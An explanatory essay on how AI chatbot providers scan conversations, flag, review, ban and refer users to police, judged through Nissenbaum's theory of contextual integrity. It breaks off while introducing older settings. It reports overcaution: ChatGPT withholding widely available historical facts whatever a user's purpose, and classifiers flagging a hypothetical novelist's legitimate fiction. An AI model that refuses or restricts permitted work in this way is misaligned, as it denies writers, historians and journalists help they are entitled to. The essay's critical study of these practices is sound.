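# Misuse flagging by AI companies: false positives, individual rights and contextual integrity

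## How do AI companies detect and punish suspected misuse?

Companies that run AI chatbots check what users write for signs of misuse and act against the accounts they suspect. Software does most of the checking, and it runs on ordinary conversations as well as suspicious ones. When it flags what looks like a planned attack, a fraud or an image of child abuse, the company may withhold the answer, warn the user, or restrict or close the account, and occasionally it tells the police.

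A *provider* is a company that runs a model and can read or scan what users write to it. A *flag* is a mark that an automated system puts on a conversation or account to indicate suspected misuse. A *sanction* is the action the provider then takes against the user, from a warning to a ban. A *proactive referral* is a report about a user that the provider makes to the police or another state authority without being asked.

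The practice raises a question about privacy, since people tell chatbots things they would tell few others. One way to approach it is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the legitimate norms of the setting it comes from. Screening a very large number of people for rare wrongdoing will also flag some who did nothing wrong, and how many depends on choices that users never see.

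United States law leaves most of those choices to the provider. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to their users' communications. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that the act has exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business, protecting the provider's own rights and property, and emergencies. Providers usually rely on their privacy policies for consent, though critics often question whether that is enough. If a provider finds child sexual abuse material, it must notify a clearing house called the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Providers have no duty to search for this material, and one federal appeals court described them as "free to choose not to search their users' data."

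OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, have both chosen to search, and both publish descriptions of how they do it.

### The automated scan

A hypothetical novelist is writing a thriller about a bombing at a railway station, and her requests to a chatbot are the sort any thriller writer might make. Over three weeks she asks how the police respond to such an attack, what survivors tend to remember, and how real attackers behaved beforehand. She also pastes in draft chapters for comment. Some are in the bomber's voice, and in one he names the station, the day and the train.

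OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, a help page, describes automated tools that check everything a user types, the user's uploads and the model's replies. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists and other monitoring systems. A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, such as "threat" and "no threat". Hash-matching turns an image into a short code and compares that code with the codes of known illegal images.

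Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several at once during a conversation, each set up to detect one type of violation. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material.

The scan either flags the text or does not, and at this stage a human may not have read any of it. The novelist could easily be flagged by mistake, because her bomber's monologue and a real bomber's message could share whole sentences, and those sentences may not show her different purpose. OpenAI concedes that its automated systems can pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Running many classifiers side by side increases her risk, because a wrong result from any one of them, on any scan, is enough to flag her.

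People can also flag chats. OpenAI accepts reports about chats that users have shared, so if the novelist sends a friend a link to her conversation, someone who opens it without knowing about the book could report her. In its European report for 2024, OpenAI said that it both detected content proactively and responded to outside notices.

### Blocking an answer and flagging a person

Most people who encounter these systems do so through a refusal. OpenAI typically responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked reply, and it may also stop the user from sharing the chat. Anthropic's real-time safeguards also block or limit some outputs, though the company says in its *Usage Policy* that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

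The novelist would run into blocks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises a post of 30 October 2026 in which OpenAI announced tighter limits on questions about past mass attacks. ChatGPT is to give less detail about the attackers, their weapons and how they obtained them, even when the same facts are on other websites. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so explaining that she is writing a book would not help her. This is a nuisance, and may be a serious one for a historian or a journalist, but the only consequence is a missing answer, which the novelist can look for in a library.

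A flag on her account is different because it stays with her. A stranger may then read her drafts, and she can lose the account or be visited by police. Anthropic lets some people avoid the blocks through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which adjust the safeguards for approved applicants, but the policy names no such program for fiction.

One of OpenAI's October measures falls between the two. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously wherever the information could be misused. The chapter the novelist pasted in on Monday can therefore change the answers she gets on Thursday, even though nobody has suspended her and perhaps nobody has looked at her account. She would find this hard to tell apart from the model's ordinary caution, and therefore hard to complain about. OpenAI is also working on automated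 ways to step in, including ending the chat, when a conversation suggests that someone is fixating on violence, which literally describes a person three weeks into writing a novel about a bombing.

### From one conversation to the whole account

OpenAI says it looks for patterns within long conversations and across separate ones because a single message may look harmless while a series of them does not. Its systems analyse behaviour as well as content. This step therefore uses the user's history to produce some judgement of how risky the account is. Anthropic likewise reports taking "account-level actions". Neither company's description includes a formula for weighing signals or a figure for how much suspicion is enough.

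A longer conversation history could help the novelist because it includes her chapter outline and her worries about a deadline, and nobody who read those would think she was a bomber. But it also includes three weeks of questions about bombings, which is the kind of pattern these systems are designed to detect. Whether the outline outweighs the questions depends on how the system combines them.

The same goes for anyone whose work regularly involves a disturbing subject, such as a scholar of terrorism or a moderator of violent content. Wrong flags at this step probably fall repeatedly on the same people, who may be suspected, cleared, and suspected again for the same reason.

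### Human review

At OpenAI, trained staff next review the flagged conversation. They consider the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern over time. They then decide whether the user broke the rules or may commit violence, whether the case needs closer review, or whether they can dismiss it as low risk. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information, keeps their work inside secure systems and holds them to confidentiality.

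At this stage, a person reads the novelist's text for the first time. Even if the reviewer clears her, she loses some privacy, because the reviewer has seen her unpublished chapters and whatever else she mentioned in the same chat. OpenAI does not mention telling users about flags that its reviewers dismiss. If it does not tell them, cleared users won't know there was a review to object to.

People also read some chats that have not been flagged. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those chats contain sensitive personal information. That program is separate from misuse review. On child abuse, OpenAI has stated that its experts review material only when a classifier flags it. But users who have never been flagged still cannot assume that only software has read their chats.

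OpenAI's and Anthropic's written policies require different degrees of certainty before the companies act. OpenAI revokes access when it has *determined* that a bannable offence took place. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users, or limit or terminate their access, if it *suspects* that they *may* have broken the policy, and its Usage Policy does not promise human review first. Such terms tend to allow a company more discretion than it uses, so the wording is weak evidence of practice. But Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the policy part of the contract that every consumer accepts.

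How much a reviewer protects the novelist depends on how long the reviewer can spend on her case. There is little public evidence about reviewers' capacity, and most of it concerns OpenAI. In a statement quoted by Futurism's Noor Al-Sibai, OpenAI said "a small team" reads the conversations of users who seem to be planning harm and can ban them. In its long-term plans for encrypting chats, the company promised to fully automate detection and send only serious misuse and critical risks to "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". According to the summary of the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the few reviewers have millions of ChatGPT messages to go through and "cannot keep up".

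A team that cannot keep up with flagged cases has four options, each with drawbacks. It can raise the threshold for flagging and miss more real misuse. It can spend less time on each case, which most hurts users like the novelist, whose innocence shows only in the surrounding text. It can let the software impose some sanctions without human review, or it can improve the software.

OpenAI reported progress on the last of these in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026 to announce a new image-detection tool. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) gives the results of OpenAI's initial evaluation on images uploaded to ChatGPT. The tool found nearly as many abuse images as before while sending 48% fewer images to reviewers, and the share of reviewed images that showed abuse about doubled. These figures are consistent,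 since finding about the same number of abuse images in a queue 52% as long makes each reviewed image about 1.9 times as likely to show abuse.

If dropping 48% of the images from the review queue missed almost no abuse, then almost none of those images showed any. At least nearly half of the images the old system selected for review were therefore innocent, and the share may have been much higher.

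### Sanction and appeal

Suppose the hurried reviewer opens the chapter in which the bomber names his train and mistakes it for a real plan. OpenAI's help page says bans are for "a very limited set of circumstances" and egregious behaviour. Violence is one of those circumstances, and the company has a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools to assist violence. It aims to revoke access immediately once it finds a bannable offence, so the novelist might not get a warning first.

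OpenAI may also close a banned user's other accounts and take steps to detect and stop new ones. Anthropic's sanctions are more graded. It can warn a user, or throttle (slow or cap), limit, suspend or terminate their access. Its policy also forbids using a different account to get around a ban. That rule is sensible against real offenders, but a wrongly banned user who signs up again also breaks it, and a second ban for doing so would be correct.

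OpenAI lets users appeal. The novelist can explain the book and perhaps supply the manuscript. The company then reviews the appeal "to confirm the outcome" and either upholds the ban or restores her account. The main value of an appeal is that it gives the provider evidence it lacked the first time, but it also requires somebody to read her text again. Appeals correct only the errors that users contest, and they don't help someone who needed the account the same day.

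### Referral to the police

OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply when they show signs of serious real-world harm, rating the overall risk against structured criteria. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with the difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies law enforcement. US law permits this but does not require it. De Mello Barreto notes that a provider may disclose communications when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

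OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible, reasoning that a dangerous user may never state the target, means or timing of an attack. This is reasonable, since people planning violence have good reason to be vague. But flexibility also makes the criteria somewhat worse at separating dangerous users from harmless ones. A novelist, for example, might specify all three details because a thriller needs them.

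A referral to the police sends a user's words outside the company, and it is the hardest step for a provider to undo. Even if an appeal restores the account, the police still know the user's name and may already have visited their home. OpenAI also has a milder form of outside disclosure for teenagers. In rare cases, it may notify parents when its system and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress. The notice contains only the information needed to support the teenager's safety, and parents do not receive the conversations.

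OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline for comparison, and the announcement doesn't break the figure down either. The figure could reflect great restraint or poor detection, and readers can't tell which without knowing how many cases OpenAI investigated and what the police found. The company plans to publish a regular Community Safety Report, and Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, says the first is due in 2027.

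In its Usage Policy, Anthropic mentions reporting to the authorities only for child safety. The company reports abuse material it detects, activity that helps produce or spread it, and situations in which a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation.

### What leads to a ban

The novelist has run into the rules on violence. They are one part of a long list, and the following kinds of conduct can all cost a user an account under Anthropic's policy:

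- **Violence:** inciting or facilitating attacks or intimidation, or supporting violent extremism.
- **Weapons:** designing or making them, including explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- **Cybercrime:** breaking into systems, or writing malware and ransomware. Security research with the system owner's authorisation is allowed.
- **Child abuse material:** making, sharing or seeking it, including AI-generated images and sexualised fiction about minors. OpenAI bans users for attempting such fiction too.
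- **Fraud:** scams, phishing, forged documents and counterfeit goods.
- **Bulk accounts:** creating accounts by automation, or running several to avoid detection.
- **Unsupported regions:** using the service, or giving others access to it, in breach of the policy on supported countries.

The full policy also covers election interference, surveillance, erotic chats, the use of Claude's outputs to train another model without permission, and plagiarism. A student who hands in an AI-assisted essay without permission therefore breaches the same policy as someone designing a nerve agent. Plagiarism must be far more common than nerve agent design, which affects how likely a flag for each is to be correct.

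The evidence also differs by type of conduct. A threat appears in what the user wrote, while bulk accounts and use from unsupported regions presumably show up in sign-up details and connection data. A company could therefore flag someone by mistake for reasons unrelated to what they wrote. For example, a small office that shares one internet connection could look like one person with a dozen accounts.

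The policy treats fiction inconsistently. It permits clearly disclosed fiction in its rules on impersonation and forbids sexualised fiction about minors outright. Its rule against promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence does not mention fiction, so a novelist has to trust whoever applies the rule to see that a chapter can depict a bombing without glorifying it.

The list of prohibited uses has grown. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) addressed cybersecurity and the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In October 2026, Anthropic also prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", with effect from 12 November. *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) reported the change on 8 October, together with tighter election rules.

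Anthropic said, as background to the rule, that it is highly uncertain about the moral status of Claude and similar models. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that the company intends the rule for extreme cases, in which a user is repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing are exempt. Anthropic still enforces the rule mainly through Claude's ability to end abusive conversations, introduced in August 2025. So for now the usual consequence is closer to a blocked answer than to a ban, although the policy's full range of sanctions is available.

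Many users come close to breaking the rule. Caswell (2026), in *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*, cites research finding that one in three Americans swear at AI chatbots. Swearing does not break the rule, but a system that enforces it has to find a few gratuitously cruel users among a great many irritated ones. To do that it has to guess at each user's purpose, which it failed to do correctly in the novelist's case. If her next book has a character who torments a robot, the exemption protects her only if the system or a reviewer recognises the scene as fiction. Each new rule that a provider enforces by scanning gives every user another way to be flagged by mistake.

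### The vocabulary of error

Statisticians classify a screening system's result for each user as a true positive, a false positive, a true negative or a false negative.

| | User really misused the service | User did nothing of the kind |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags the user** | Correct flag | False positive |
| **System does not flag the user** | Missed misuse | Correctly left alone |

A *false positive* is a flag or sanction against someone who did not do what the system is meant to detect. The novelist is an example. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent users (the right-hand column) whom the system flags. *Sensitivity* is the share of real misuse (the left-hand column) that the system flags. The *base rate* is the share of all users (both columns) who are misusing the service.

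People often confuse the false-positive rate with the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flags that are correct and is calculated along the top row. If innocent users vastly outnumber guilty ones, a tiny fraction of the right-hand column can still hold more people than the whole left-hand column. A provider could then truthfully report a very low false-positive rate while most of its flags were wrong.

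The terms apply to conversations as well as users, and the choice matters because one user may have hundreds of conversations, each of which could be misjudged. They also apply separately at each step. If a reviewer clears the novelist, she is a false positive of the scan but a correct result of the review. A provider that loosens its threshold for a flag moves people up from the bottom row in both columns, so it catches more real misuse but also flags more innocent users.

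The provider can offer the novelist a justification for each step: she accepted the terms, her reviewer has a duty of confidentiality, she can appeal the ban, and it tells the police only about cases that look imminent and credible. These justifications would be the same whether the system had wrongly flagged ten people or ten million. None of them includes the *aggregate false-positive burden*, which is the total harm that wrong flags and sanctions do to innocent users across everyone screened. Can a practice be acceptable to each user individually but unacceptable in its total effect?

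## What is contextual integrity, and how does it judge a flow of information?

Whether a provider may scan a user's messages, show them to its staff or report them to the police depends on what privacy protects. Nissenbaum developed her answer in response to earlier forms of surveillance, such as loyalty cards that recorded purchases and cameras that filmed the streets. The leading theories of privacy gave little reason to object to either, because the people observed were in public. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that such surveillance can still violate privacy, because people follow norms about who may learn what even in public. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", in which different areas of social life have their own standards of fairness.

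Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, developed the argument into a general theory. She argues that people have a right to live in a world where personal information mostly flows as they expect, and where those expectations fit the wider principles of social life. The expectations come from *contexts*, which are social settings such as health care, education or friendship, each with its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. Contexts are distinct from places, so a teaching hospital can belong to both health care and education, as Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak point out in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (2024).

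### The five elements of a flow

A *flow* is any passage of information from one party to another. Five elements describe it:

- **Sender:** who passes the information on.
- **Recipient:** who gets it.
- **Subject:** whom it is about.
- **Information type:** what kind of information it is, such as a diagnosis or a salary.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition under which it may pass, such as confidentiality, consent or legal compulsion.

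The people involved count by their roles, so "a doctor" matters and the doctor's name does not.

Suppose a family doctor sends a man's heart tests to a cardiologist, in confidence, so that the cardiologist can treat him. The norms of health care allow this. If the doctor sends the tests to the man's employer instead, she violates his privacy, even if the sender, subject, information and promise of confidence are all the same as before. Changing any of the other elements can have the same effect:

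| Element changed | New flow | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The doctor sends the tests to the man's employer | The employer has no part in treating him |
| Sender | The employer gets hold of the tests and sends them to the cardiologist | The employer had no business with them |
| Subject | The doctor sends the tests of the man's brother | The cardiologist is not treating the brother |
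| Information type | The doctor sends her notes on the man's marriage | The cardiologist does not need them |
| Transmission principle | The doctor tells the cardiologist to share the tests with anyone | The man told his doctor about his heart in confidence |

Real violations often change several elements at once. Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy* compares a doctor who shares records with another doctor to one who sells them to a marketing company. The sale changes both the recipient and the condition under which the records are shared.

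The transmission principle is the least familiar element. Kumar and her co-authors suggest finding it by completing the sentence "This information flow is fine IF…". The principle can also change without anyone noticing. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that a street camera removes the condition of reciprocity, because people can see a passer-by looking at them but cannot see who is behind the camera. She is replying to the defence that any passer-by could see the same things.

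There is some evidence that people judge flows this way. Nissenbaum and the technology ethicist Kirsten Martin ran two large surveys in which respondents rated short descriptions of information practices that varied in the five elements. Changing any of the five affected the ratings, and respondents read a description differently when it left one out. Such surveys show what people expect, but not that their expectations are right.

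*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) used the elements to study scams. Language models played people who were asked for private details, such as a bank account number. In the baseline runs, the models always shared the details when the right recipient needed them and always withheld them when there was no need and the wrong person was asking. They did worse when the need was real but the wrong person was asking, as when a fellow student asks for the bank details that a billing office needs for a refund. Because these were simulations, the results are little evidence of how often people make this mistake, but they show why it is worth checking the recipient separately from the need.

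The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add another element to the list: *use*, meaning what the recipient does with the information. She has said she is increasingly persuaded. Without it, a company that finds a new purpose for data it already holds may seem to have changed nothing, which matters for a provider that scans messages it has already received.

### Two stages of judgment

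An analyst using the theory judges a new practice in two stages, first comparing the new flow of information with the entrenched norms of its context. If any element of the flow departs from those norms, the practice is a *prima facie* violation, which means it is presumed wrong until someone shows otherwise.

The analyst then asks whether the new practice is morally better than the old norm. This involves three sets of considerations:

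- the interests of the people affected, including who gains and who loses
- moral and political values, such as autonomy, fairness and free speech
- the purposes of the context itself.

Like other approaches to privacy, contextual integrity weighs interests and values, but it is distinctive in also considering the purposes of the context. For instance, a simple weighing of interests might favour letting employers see applicants' medical records if they stood to gain enough. But patients who feared this might lie to their doctors or stay away, which would endanger their own health and other people's, and so damage health care itself.

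The purposes of a context can also count against the person the information is about. Doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials, even though this departs from strict confidentiality. Nissenbaum accepts this because it serves the aims of health care, and she denies that it is a general trade of patients' interests against everyone else's. So at this point in the analysis, a benefit to society supports a flow only if it is the kind of benefit the context exists to provide. The analyst must defend any other benefit on broader moral and political grounds.

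### The decision heuristic

Nissenbaum's 2010 book breaks the two stages into nine steps. Kumar and colleagues worked through them to assess whether data from Fitbits, wearable devices that record steps, heart rate and sleep, should flow into health care. They drew on interviews with 54 people about the devices.

1. **Describe the practice as flows of information.** A Fitbit sends its readings to the company's servers, from which they can go on to a doctor or an insurer.
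2. **Identify the context.** It is health care, but doctors want the data to treat patients and insurers want it to set prices, and these purposes can conflict.
3. **Identify subjects, senders and recipients.** The wearer is usually both subject and sender. But the company can also send the data, and two interviewees noted that a dog or a child might be wearing the device.
4. **Identify the transmission principles.** The interviews yielded eleven, including need, consent, secrecy and getting something in return.
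5. **Find the entrenched norms and the departures from them.** Patients normally choose to tell a doctor about their exercise when the doctor needs to know. The device makes the information far more detailed and can send it automatically.
6. **Make a prima facie assessment.** Automatic sending probably breaches the norm, because patients can no longer explain the data. One interviewee's Fitbit had recorded dozens of flights of stairs during a hurricane because the air pressure changed. (Accuracy is not one of the five elements, but patients expect it of anything a doctor relies on.)
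7. **Consider harms, freedom, power and justice.** Insurers could use the data to raise premiums, and poorer customers would probably pay more.
8. **Consider the purposes of the context.** Dearer insurance would keep some people from getting care. By contrast, a Fitbit that warns its wearer of a possible irregular heartbeat leaves the wearer to decide whether to see a doctor, which fits the old norm.
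9. **Recommend for or against the practice.** The data should not go to insurers automatically, but patients should be free to take it to their doctors.

Much of the analysis takes place in steps 7 and 8, which an analyst cannot complete from the interviews alone. Kumar and colleagues drew on research about insurance pricing to conclude that poorer customers would lose out. An analyst who trusted Fitbit's claims about preventing disease might have made a different recommendation.

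A more recent guide, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, shortens the procedure. It lists three possible results of comparing a flow with the norms. The flow may conform, which ends the analysis. It may breach a norm, or no existing norm may cover it (a *lacuna*). A breach or a lacuna leads to the evaluation of interests, values and purposes.

### Writing norms in formal logic

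If norms have a fixed structure, a computer might be able to check whether an organisation follows them. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) expresses norms in temporal logic, a branch of logic for stating what must happen before or after something else. The paper shows that temporal logic can express many of the rules in American privacy laws, including HIPAA, the main law on health information.

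One HIPAA rule is that a health organisation may give a patient his or her own psychotherapy notes only if the patient's psychiatrist has already approved. A simplified version in symbols is:

```
send(a, b, m) ∧ contains(m, b, psychotherapy-notes)
∧ inrole(a, health-organisation) ∧ inrole(b, patient)
    →  Once ∃c [ inrole(c, psychiatrist) ∧ send(c, a, approval) ]
```

Here ∧ means "and", → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too", ∃c means "there is some person c", and *Once* means "at some time up to now". The formula means that if organisation *a* sends patient *b* a message *m* containing *b*'s psychotherapy notes, then some psychiatrist *c* must have sent an approval to *a*. A complete version would also specify that *c* is this patient's psychiatrist and that the approval is for these notes.

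All five elements are present. *a* is the sender, and *b* is both the recipient and the subject. The notes are the information type, and everything to the right of the arrow is the transmission principle.

This is a *negative norm*, which forbids a flow unless a condition holds. A *positive norm* permits one, such as the HIPAA rule that lets hospitals disclose health information for treatment. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, explain how the two kinds combine. A flow is acceptable if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it:

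(P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ …

where ∨ means "or". A flow that nobody has forbidden is therefore still unacceptable if no norm permits it.

Software can check some of these conditions from an organisation's records, such as whether an approval arrived before the notes went out. Purposes and beliefs are harder to check. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime, but a log of messages does not show what the hospital suspected. Datta and colleagues leave such conditions to human auditors. OpenAI's test for contacting the police, an imminent and credible risk of harm, is hard for software to check for the same reason. The logic also covers only the first stage of the theory, because it can establish that a flow follows a norm but not that the norm is good.

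### Privacy as control and privacy as secrecy

Contextual integrity is an alternative to two older ideas of privacy. One is that privacy is control over information about oneself, which in practice usually means consent. The other is that privacy is secrecy, so people lose some privacy whenever others learn something about them.

Suppose a woman books a hospital appointment online and clicks "I agree" to terms that let the hospital sell her diagnosis to a drug marketer. She tells her doctor about her depression, and the hospital sells the diagnosis. On a simple consent view, the hospital did nothing wrong, because she agreed. On the secrecy view, she lost privacy twice, first to the doctor and then to the marketer. Under contextual integrity, she lost no privacy by telling the doctor, but the sale is a prima facie violation and would be hard to defend as good for health care.

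A defender of consent could reply that the woman never really consented because she did not read the terms, and that clearer terms might solve the problem. Nissenbaum (2011) doubts this in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, because even good notices rely on people being able to understand every relevant fact when they agree. The two theories would still differ if she had understood the terms and agreed. On the control view, her consent would be enough to justify the flow. In contextual integrity, consent is one transmission principle among many, and it may not be enough under the norms of health care. This protects people from bad agreements, but it also means that the norms of a setting can override what an individual wants.

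When people say that society must trade privacy for security, Nissenbaum thinks they assume that privacy means stopping information from flowing. If privacy means appropriate flow instead, information that security properly requires can be shared without any loss of privacy. This definition makes privacy easier to reconcile with other goals, but it also makes it easier to argue that nothing violated it. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis complained that few violations are clear-cut under the theory, because efficiency, security and other competing values are part of the test for whether privacy was violated. Under a theory based on consent, it is at least clear that a company did wrong if it never disclosed what it was doing.

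### Objections to the theory

Nissenbaum called the first stage "inherently conservative" because it counts any departure from custom as a problem. She answers that the second stage allows a better practice to replace an old one. She still gives custom the benefit of the doubt, because she thinks an established norm usually reflects a settled compromise between many interests. Critics may say that it reflects what powerful people wanted. She accepts that it may, and hopes that a careful evaluation would expose this.

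This reply works for good innovations but less well for bad traditions. In Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's procedure, the analysis stops when a flow conforms to existing norms, so an unjust custom never reaches the evaluation step. An analyst could choose to evaluate it anyway, but the procedure doesn't require it.

Customs can also shift slowly. Diamantis argues that a company could move towards an unacceptable practice in steps too small for anyone to protest, and that each step would become part of the norm for judging the next. He quotes Nissenbaum, who admits that the framework appears to offer no buffer against "insidious shifts in practice". She hopes that social settings are robust enough to resist. That seems optimistic where one company designs the setting and can change it every week.

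A new setting may have no settled norms to compare a flow of information with. Nissenbaum's earlier method was to borrow norms from an older setting that resembles the new one. She compared using a search engine to doing research in a public library, where readers expect librarians to keep their borrowing confidential, and concluded that search companies should not share people's searches. Diamantis pointed out that his local library also required his driving licence before lending him a book. By the same analogy, Google could demand identification before every search. An analogy does not determine which of the older setting's norms should carry over, so the analyst has to choose.

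By 2019 Nissenbaum had concluded that the analyst does not need an older counterpart for a new practice. It may be enough to map the flow and then evaluate it directly in terms of interests, values and purposes. The later guide treats a lacuna the same way. This answers the objection, but it means that the analysis of a practice as new as chatbot scanning may have to rest almost entirely on the evaluation, which is the part people disagree about most.

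Much of that disagreement concerns who decides what a setting is for. *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (Rule, 2019) argued that conscientious analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions, because terms such as "justice" and "democracy" are contested, and so are the purposes of a setting. Nissenbaum regards people who use a search engine as researchers, but Diamantis expects Google to describe them as consumers of its services or as a product for its advertisers. He thinks this uncertainty would favour whichever side could afford better lawyers in court, usually the company.

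Nissenbaum concedes that people dispute purposes even in health care, where some put prevention ahead of cure. Kumar and colleagues add that the later steps of the heuristic can reveal unfair effects on people who had little say in setting the norms, as in their insurance example. Neither reply settles whose view of the purposes should prevail. Diamantis suggests that the theory could be based on one party's perspective, such as that of the person the information is about, though he thinks such changes would remove some of the theory's defining features.

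Rule does not claim that any rival theory would do better, and theories based on consent or secrecy don't handle even ordinary cases like the hospital's sale well. His objection most weakens the idea that anyone who follows the heuristic's steps will get the same answer. It affects the five elements less, because people can use them to agree on what a company changed even if they disagree about whether it should have. But a verdict under the theory depends on a sound account of the setting's purposes, and a company's own account of what its service is for deserves no special authority.

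## Do the norms of chatbot use allow scanning, human review and police referral?

Contextual integrity requires a fresh judgment whenever information goes to someone new or serves a new purpose, so a single police referral requires several judgments. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. It has no separate stage for sanctions such as a ban. That stage belongs after review, because a ban puts the user's words to a new use even if nobody outside the company sees them.

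| Stage | Sender and recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | User to the provider's model | Thoughts, questions, drafts | To get a reply |
| Detection | Provider to its own software | The same text, plus a flag if the software finds something | To find violations or risks |
| Review | Provider to its reviewers | The flagged text and the chats around it | To decide whether the user broke the rules or may be dangerous |
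| Sanction | Reviewers or software to whoever controls accounts | A finding against the user | To enforce the provider's rules |
| Referral | Provider to the police | Some or all of the conversation, often with account details | To prevent harm, as the provider judges it and the law permits |
| Later use | Police to prosecutors and courts | The conversation and account details, as evidence | To punish |

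When a company scans chats for misuse, the text stays within the company but is used for a new purpose. At review, a person reads it. If the company then sanctions the user, it bases a finding against her on what she wrote. If it refers her to the police, the text leaves the company, and if the case goes to court, the text is used to punish someone rather than to prevent harm.

The subject throughout is the user, along with anyone she has written about. But the provider can misidentify the subject. If a reviewer mistakes the bomber's monologue for the novelist's own plan, the reviewer treats information about an invented man as information about her, and everyone who handles the case afterwards works from that mistake.

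Cheon and colleagues compare each stage with the original conversation instead of with the stage before it. Otherwise each change might look small enough to accept, and nobody would notice how far the text had moved from its original context.

### What users think of sharing chats

Whether any of these changes breaches a norm depends on what the norms are, and one way to find out is to ask users. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 adult ChatGPT users in the United States. Each respondent read 30 short descriptions in which somebody had shared the respondent's own ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random:

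- who received the conversations
- where the recipient was based
- what the recipient wanted them for
- which conversations they were
- whether the user had been asked, merely told, or not told
- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether personally identifying information had been removed.

Respondents rated how appropriate and how concerning each case was, giving 9,000 ratings on each scale. The details of the cases varied independently, so the researchers could estimate each detail's effect separately.

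Most respondents (82%) considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They ranked these conversations as more sensitive than emails and social media posts but less sensitive than phone calls and text messages. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, and about a quarter had used it for mental health support. On average, respondents leaned towards disagreeing that their chats would stay private, scoring 40 on a scale where 50 is neutral.

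Respondents disliked nearly everything in the descriptions, rating appropriateness at 37.6 out of 100 on average. Only the safeguards made a detectable difference, and their effects were small. Not telling the user lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking for consent. Leaving in identifying information lowered it by 2 points, and failing to anonymise the chats lowered it by 1.4. Even for a hospital that observed every safeguard, the estimated rating was about 41, still on the disapproving side of the scale.

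Tran and colleagues describe the largest of these effects as an effect of informed consent, but respondents rated sharing almost the same whether the user had been asked for consent or only informed (a difference of 0.4 points, not statistically significant). The result is therefore stronger evidence for informing users than for asking their consent.

The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, which fits poorly with contextual integrity. Nissenbaum and Martin's earlier surveys found that all five elements mattered. Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may object to any sharing of chats, whoever receives them. Respondents may also have paid less attention to the details because they were reading thirty near-identical paragraphs.

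The survey did not ask about misuse monitoring. None of its descriptions had a provider scanning its own users' chats, showing flagged ones to staff, banning anyone or calling the police. The closest details were "a government agency" as the recipient and "fighting terrorism" as the purpose, and neither changed the ratings significantly. But respondents were judging the release of their own chats, and nothing suggested that anyone had found a threat in them. Someone could object to having their own chats released in that situation and still want a provider to report a stranger who had typed out a plan to attack a school.

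The findings are also hard to apply to a referral, because the police need to know who the user is. That rules out anonymity and the removal of identifying details, so of the safeguards that affected ratings, only notice remains.

### A protective baseline

Because norms for chatbot use are not settled, Cheon and colleagues start from a baseline that a provider uses conversations only to produce replies and must justify any other use or transfer. They present this as a moral choice, not an observed norm. They chose it because people confide in chatbots and companies have far more information and power than users.

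The norms of chatbot use allow a company to scan and review conversations to prevent abuse, since keeping a service safe is a legitimate aim, provided the company discloses the scope and standards of both. Sending conversations to the state must meet much stricter conditions, and the company has to show that it meets them.

To find those conditions, they looked at three older settings:

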